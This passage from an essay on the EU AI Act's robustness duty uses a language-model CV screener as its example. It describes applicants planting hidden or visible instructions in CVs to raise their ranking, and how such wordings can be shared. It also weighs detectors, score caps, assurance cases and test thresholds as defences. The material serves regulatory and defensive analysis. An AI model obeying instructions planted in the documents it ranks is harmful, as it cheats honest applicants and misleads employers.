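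This measure suits an attacker who searches, and the seller can compare the result with what an attacker stands to gain. Someone who wants one interview may give up after an evening. But a company with 10,000 customers for its "optimised" CVs could spend €20,000 on finding a wording and recover it with €2 from each. The seller therefore has to consider how easily people can share an attack as well as how long it takes to find one.

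The technical file would list the testers' qualifications, access and hours, the approaches that failed, and every wording that worked. If nobody succeeds in 120 hours, the seller has shown only that these three people would need more than 120 hours. A new automated tool could also cut the time needed to a few minutes.

### Limiting the damage

The seller can also limit what a successful attack achieves. Suppose the language model's rating counts for at most 10 of 100 points, and the other 90 come from answers that applicants enter in a form and that ordinary software scores. A hidden instruction then can't add more than 10 points, however cleverly it is worded. An applicant can still lie in the form, but employers already know how to check a claimed degree.

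The seller can use past vacancies to calculate how many places on the shortlist 10 points could change. If most applicants have very similar scores, 10 points may decide the whole list. Baxi and colleagues found that added text worked most reliably in this same situation, so the limit gives the least protection where applicants are most likely to benefit from cheating.

As another precaution, a seller can remove invisible text before the model reads the file. For 100,000 CVs, Zhang and colleagues' faster detector costs about $10, and their slower one, which compares the extracted text with a picture of the page, costs about $1,340. A seller could hardly claim that either is too expensive.

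The tool's response to a suspicious file also matters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 110 of the 793 CVs flagged by the faster detector were innocent, typically containing decorative text or fragments of watermarks left by conversion software. Rejecting every flagged applicant would harm honest people, so it is safer to delete the hidden text and rank applicants on the rest of the CV.

For this approach, the technical file would contain a diagram of what the model can read and change, the rule that caps its points, tests showing that the software enforces the cap, and the calculation from past vacancies. The instructions for use would warn employers not to raise the cap.

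### An assurance case for the CV tool

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product has some property. Its author breaks a general claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and records objections that could defeat the claims. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) worked out two examples for the AI Act, one for models that handle program code and one for models that handle ordinary language. They assume that some attacks will succeed and judge a system by how well it copes with them.

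Their examples arrange safeguards in five layers: the user interface, checks on inputs, the model, checks on outputs, and whatever happens to the output afterwards. A sixth layer monitors the other five. In the code example, the developer tests whether translated programs still work and searches them for known weaknesses. The example also includes an unresolved objection, that an attacker could use complicated special cases the safeguards don't cover.

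An assurance case for the CV tool could combine the evidence from all the approaches above:

| Claim | Evidence in the technical file | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible text doesn't reach the model | Tests with white, tiny and off-page text | A new way of hiding text |
| Visible text rarely earns an undeserved place | 600 attacks on similarly qualified applicants, and 120 hours of work by experts | A published wording that works |
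| A successful attack adds at most 10 points | Tests of the scoring software | An employer who changes the weights |
| Recruiters notice most remaining errors | A trial with manipulated CVs planted among real ones | Recruiters who stop opening the files |
| The evidence applies to the current version | A log of versions and repeated tests | An unannounced change to the model |

The right-hand column makes this more useful than a folder of test reports. If someone publishes an attack wording that works, the seller can see at once which claim has failed and which others still limit the harm.

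In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) show how such an argument could change over time. They consider attacks that use unusual combinations of characters. The developer starts with a simple filter for suspicious characters, refines it as tests show which combinations affect the model, and may eventually retrain the model. Each step supports the same claim with stronger evidence. The method had not yet been tested in an experiment, and people still had to write the arguments by hand. A well-organised argument can also hide poor evidence, especially when its author wants to sell the product.

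### The risk of paper compliance

The most pessimistic view of Article 15(5) is that nobody can meet it, so companies will produce documents instead of securing their systems. Rando and colleagues don't discuss the AI Act, but their paper gives this view good technical support. If researchers can't agree on what counts as a successful attack, find the worst one or repeat each other's tests, a provider's file is mostly evidence of effort rather than security.

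*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) tries to turn the Act into checks. It lists only one under "robustness to attacks", which is whether someone conducts adversarial testing. A seller could pass that check with very little testing, such as one afternoon's work by a student. Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, but a busy auditor might well treat it as if it were.

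The Act requires an appropriate level of resistance, so the pessimists' evidence that no model resists every attack doesn't show that the duty is impossible to meet. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, though they see little improvement in the worst case. Average-case improvement helps honest job applicants a lot, because most of the cheating that Zhang and colleagues found uses hidden keywords rather than sophisticated attacks. Whether the files become mere paperwork will depend largely on the authorities, which can quickly find out whether a file describes the real product by trying a few attacks of their own.

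### Reasonable effort, updated over time

Nolte and colleagues come closest to treating Article 15 as an ordinary security duty. On their reading, the provider must regularly reassess what level is appropriate as technology changes, and balance that level against the Act's other requirements. The General Data Protection Regulation similarly requires appropriate measures to protect personal data, although no database is impossible to break into. On this view, the seller of the CV tool would be in breach if it ignored a well-known attack, but not merely because an attack succeeded.

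One objection is that reasonable effort achieves less here than in ordinary security, because an applicant can reword an instruction that the seller has blocked. And without a benchmark, "reasonable" may come to mean whatever competitors do, even if that is very little.

The Act partly answers the second objection because it refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, not to average practice. A seller who lets the model read invisible text unchecked would have trouble defending that, because checks cost little. The first objection is harder to answer. It suggests that updating filters is not enough when a successful attack could do serious harm.

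### Design and limits on use

If the model will sometimes fail, the duty could apply mainly to the system around it and to what employers may use it for. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues support a version of this view, although several of their layers are filters that an attacker can evade. David C's advice to restrict what a manipulated model can do fits the view better. The best argument for the view is that the seller can verify such restrictions. It can prove that the model adds no more than 10 points, but not that the model resists every possible sentence. The view also fits the law, since Article 15 regulates systems, not models.

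Limiting the model makes the CV tool less useful. Employers buy it because the model can recognise a good applicant whose career doesn't fit a form, and a model limited to 10 points can rarely do this. An employer may also ignore the limits once the tool is installed. Rando and colleagues warn that systems with many secret safeguards are harder for outsiders to test, so making a system look safe may leave it less well understood. This warning applies more to a stack of undisclosed filters than to a simple cap, which the seller can publish without weakening it.

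### A numerical limit

Supporters of thresholds want the duty to include a number. Tamponi and colleagues partly agree. They want tolerances that depend on the use and are stricter where the risk is higher, but they don't propose a single figure for all systems. Punzi and colleagues ask the provider to decide which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness.

A limit would be quick to check for the CV tool. Suppose a standard allowed attacks a success rate of at most 1%, shown with 95% confidence. The seller would need 299 independent attempts with no successes, or 473 with at most one. An authority could repeat such a test in a few days.

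However, a seller could pass by repeating the test. A tool whose true rate is exactly 1% passes the test of 299 attempts about 5% of the time. With 14 tries, each using new attacks, the seller has a better than even chance of passing at least once, and it might report only that result. The standard would have to require providers to register each test in advance and report all of them. It would also have to specify the testers' knowledge and preparation time.

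Rando and colleagues advise researchers to work on narrow, well-defined problems, as the field did when it limited changes to pixels, which suggests a compromise. For the CV tool, the problem might be up to 200 words of added text in a PDF file, tested on applicants with equal qualifications. A tool that fails this test is clearly too weak, but a tool that passes may still fail against longer texts or other formats. Passing would therefore be a minimum requirement, not proof that the level is appropriate.

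### When the best available defence is weak

Suppose the best known defence still lets 5% of manipulations succeed. The seller could argue that its software meets the state of the art and that the law can't demand more than anyone knows how to do. The Act's structure gives this argument some weight. The legislators knew about adversarial examples, since the Act names them, and they still classified recruitment software as high-risk instead of prohibiting it. An interpretation that kept every such tool off the market would treat high-risk software as prohibited.

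But the state of the art sets only the minimum precautions the seller must take. The residual risk must also be acceptable under Article 9, even if nobody knows how to reduce it further.

It is also unclear which technology the comparison should cover. Even the best defence for a language model that reads free text may be weak, whereas hidden instructions cannot influence how ordinary software scores a form. If the state of the art means the best way to rank applicants, the seller has to explain why it needs a language model. Dropping the model would not end manipulation, though, because applicants were already using hidden keywords to fool conventional software years ago.

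Whether a 5% success rate is acceptable depends on how employers use the tool. If each vacancy attracts 500 applicants and five of them add hidden text, an average of one manipulation succeeds for every four vacancies.

- In one version, a recruiter reads all 500 files and uses the ranking only to decide where to start. This saves less time, but a false ranking does little harm.
- In another version, the recruiter reads the top 20. She may notice and reject the manipulated CV, but nobody reads the file of the honest applicant it pushed into 21st place.
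- In a third version, the tool invites the top 20 itself and rejects the other 480. Over 10,000 vacancies, about 2,500 people would get an interview by cheating, and as many others would lose one without ever finding out.

A weak defence seems appropriate for the first version. The second is borderline, but becomes easier to justify if recruiters also read a random sample of lower-ranked files and the seller keeps looking for new attacks. The third should stay off the market until the seller redesigns it, even if no competitor has a better defence.

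The answer can also change after the sale. If a wording that almost always works spreads online and 50 of the 500 applicants use it, those 50 could in principle fill all 20 places. Baxi and colleagues' results suggest that the trick works less well when many people use it, but honest applicants might still rank below those who cheat. The seller could prepare by stating in its technical file the success rate at which it will switch off the ranking and have recruiters read the applications themselves.
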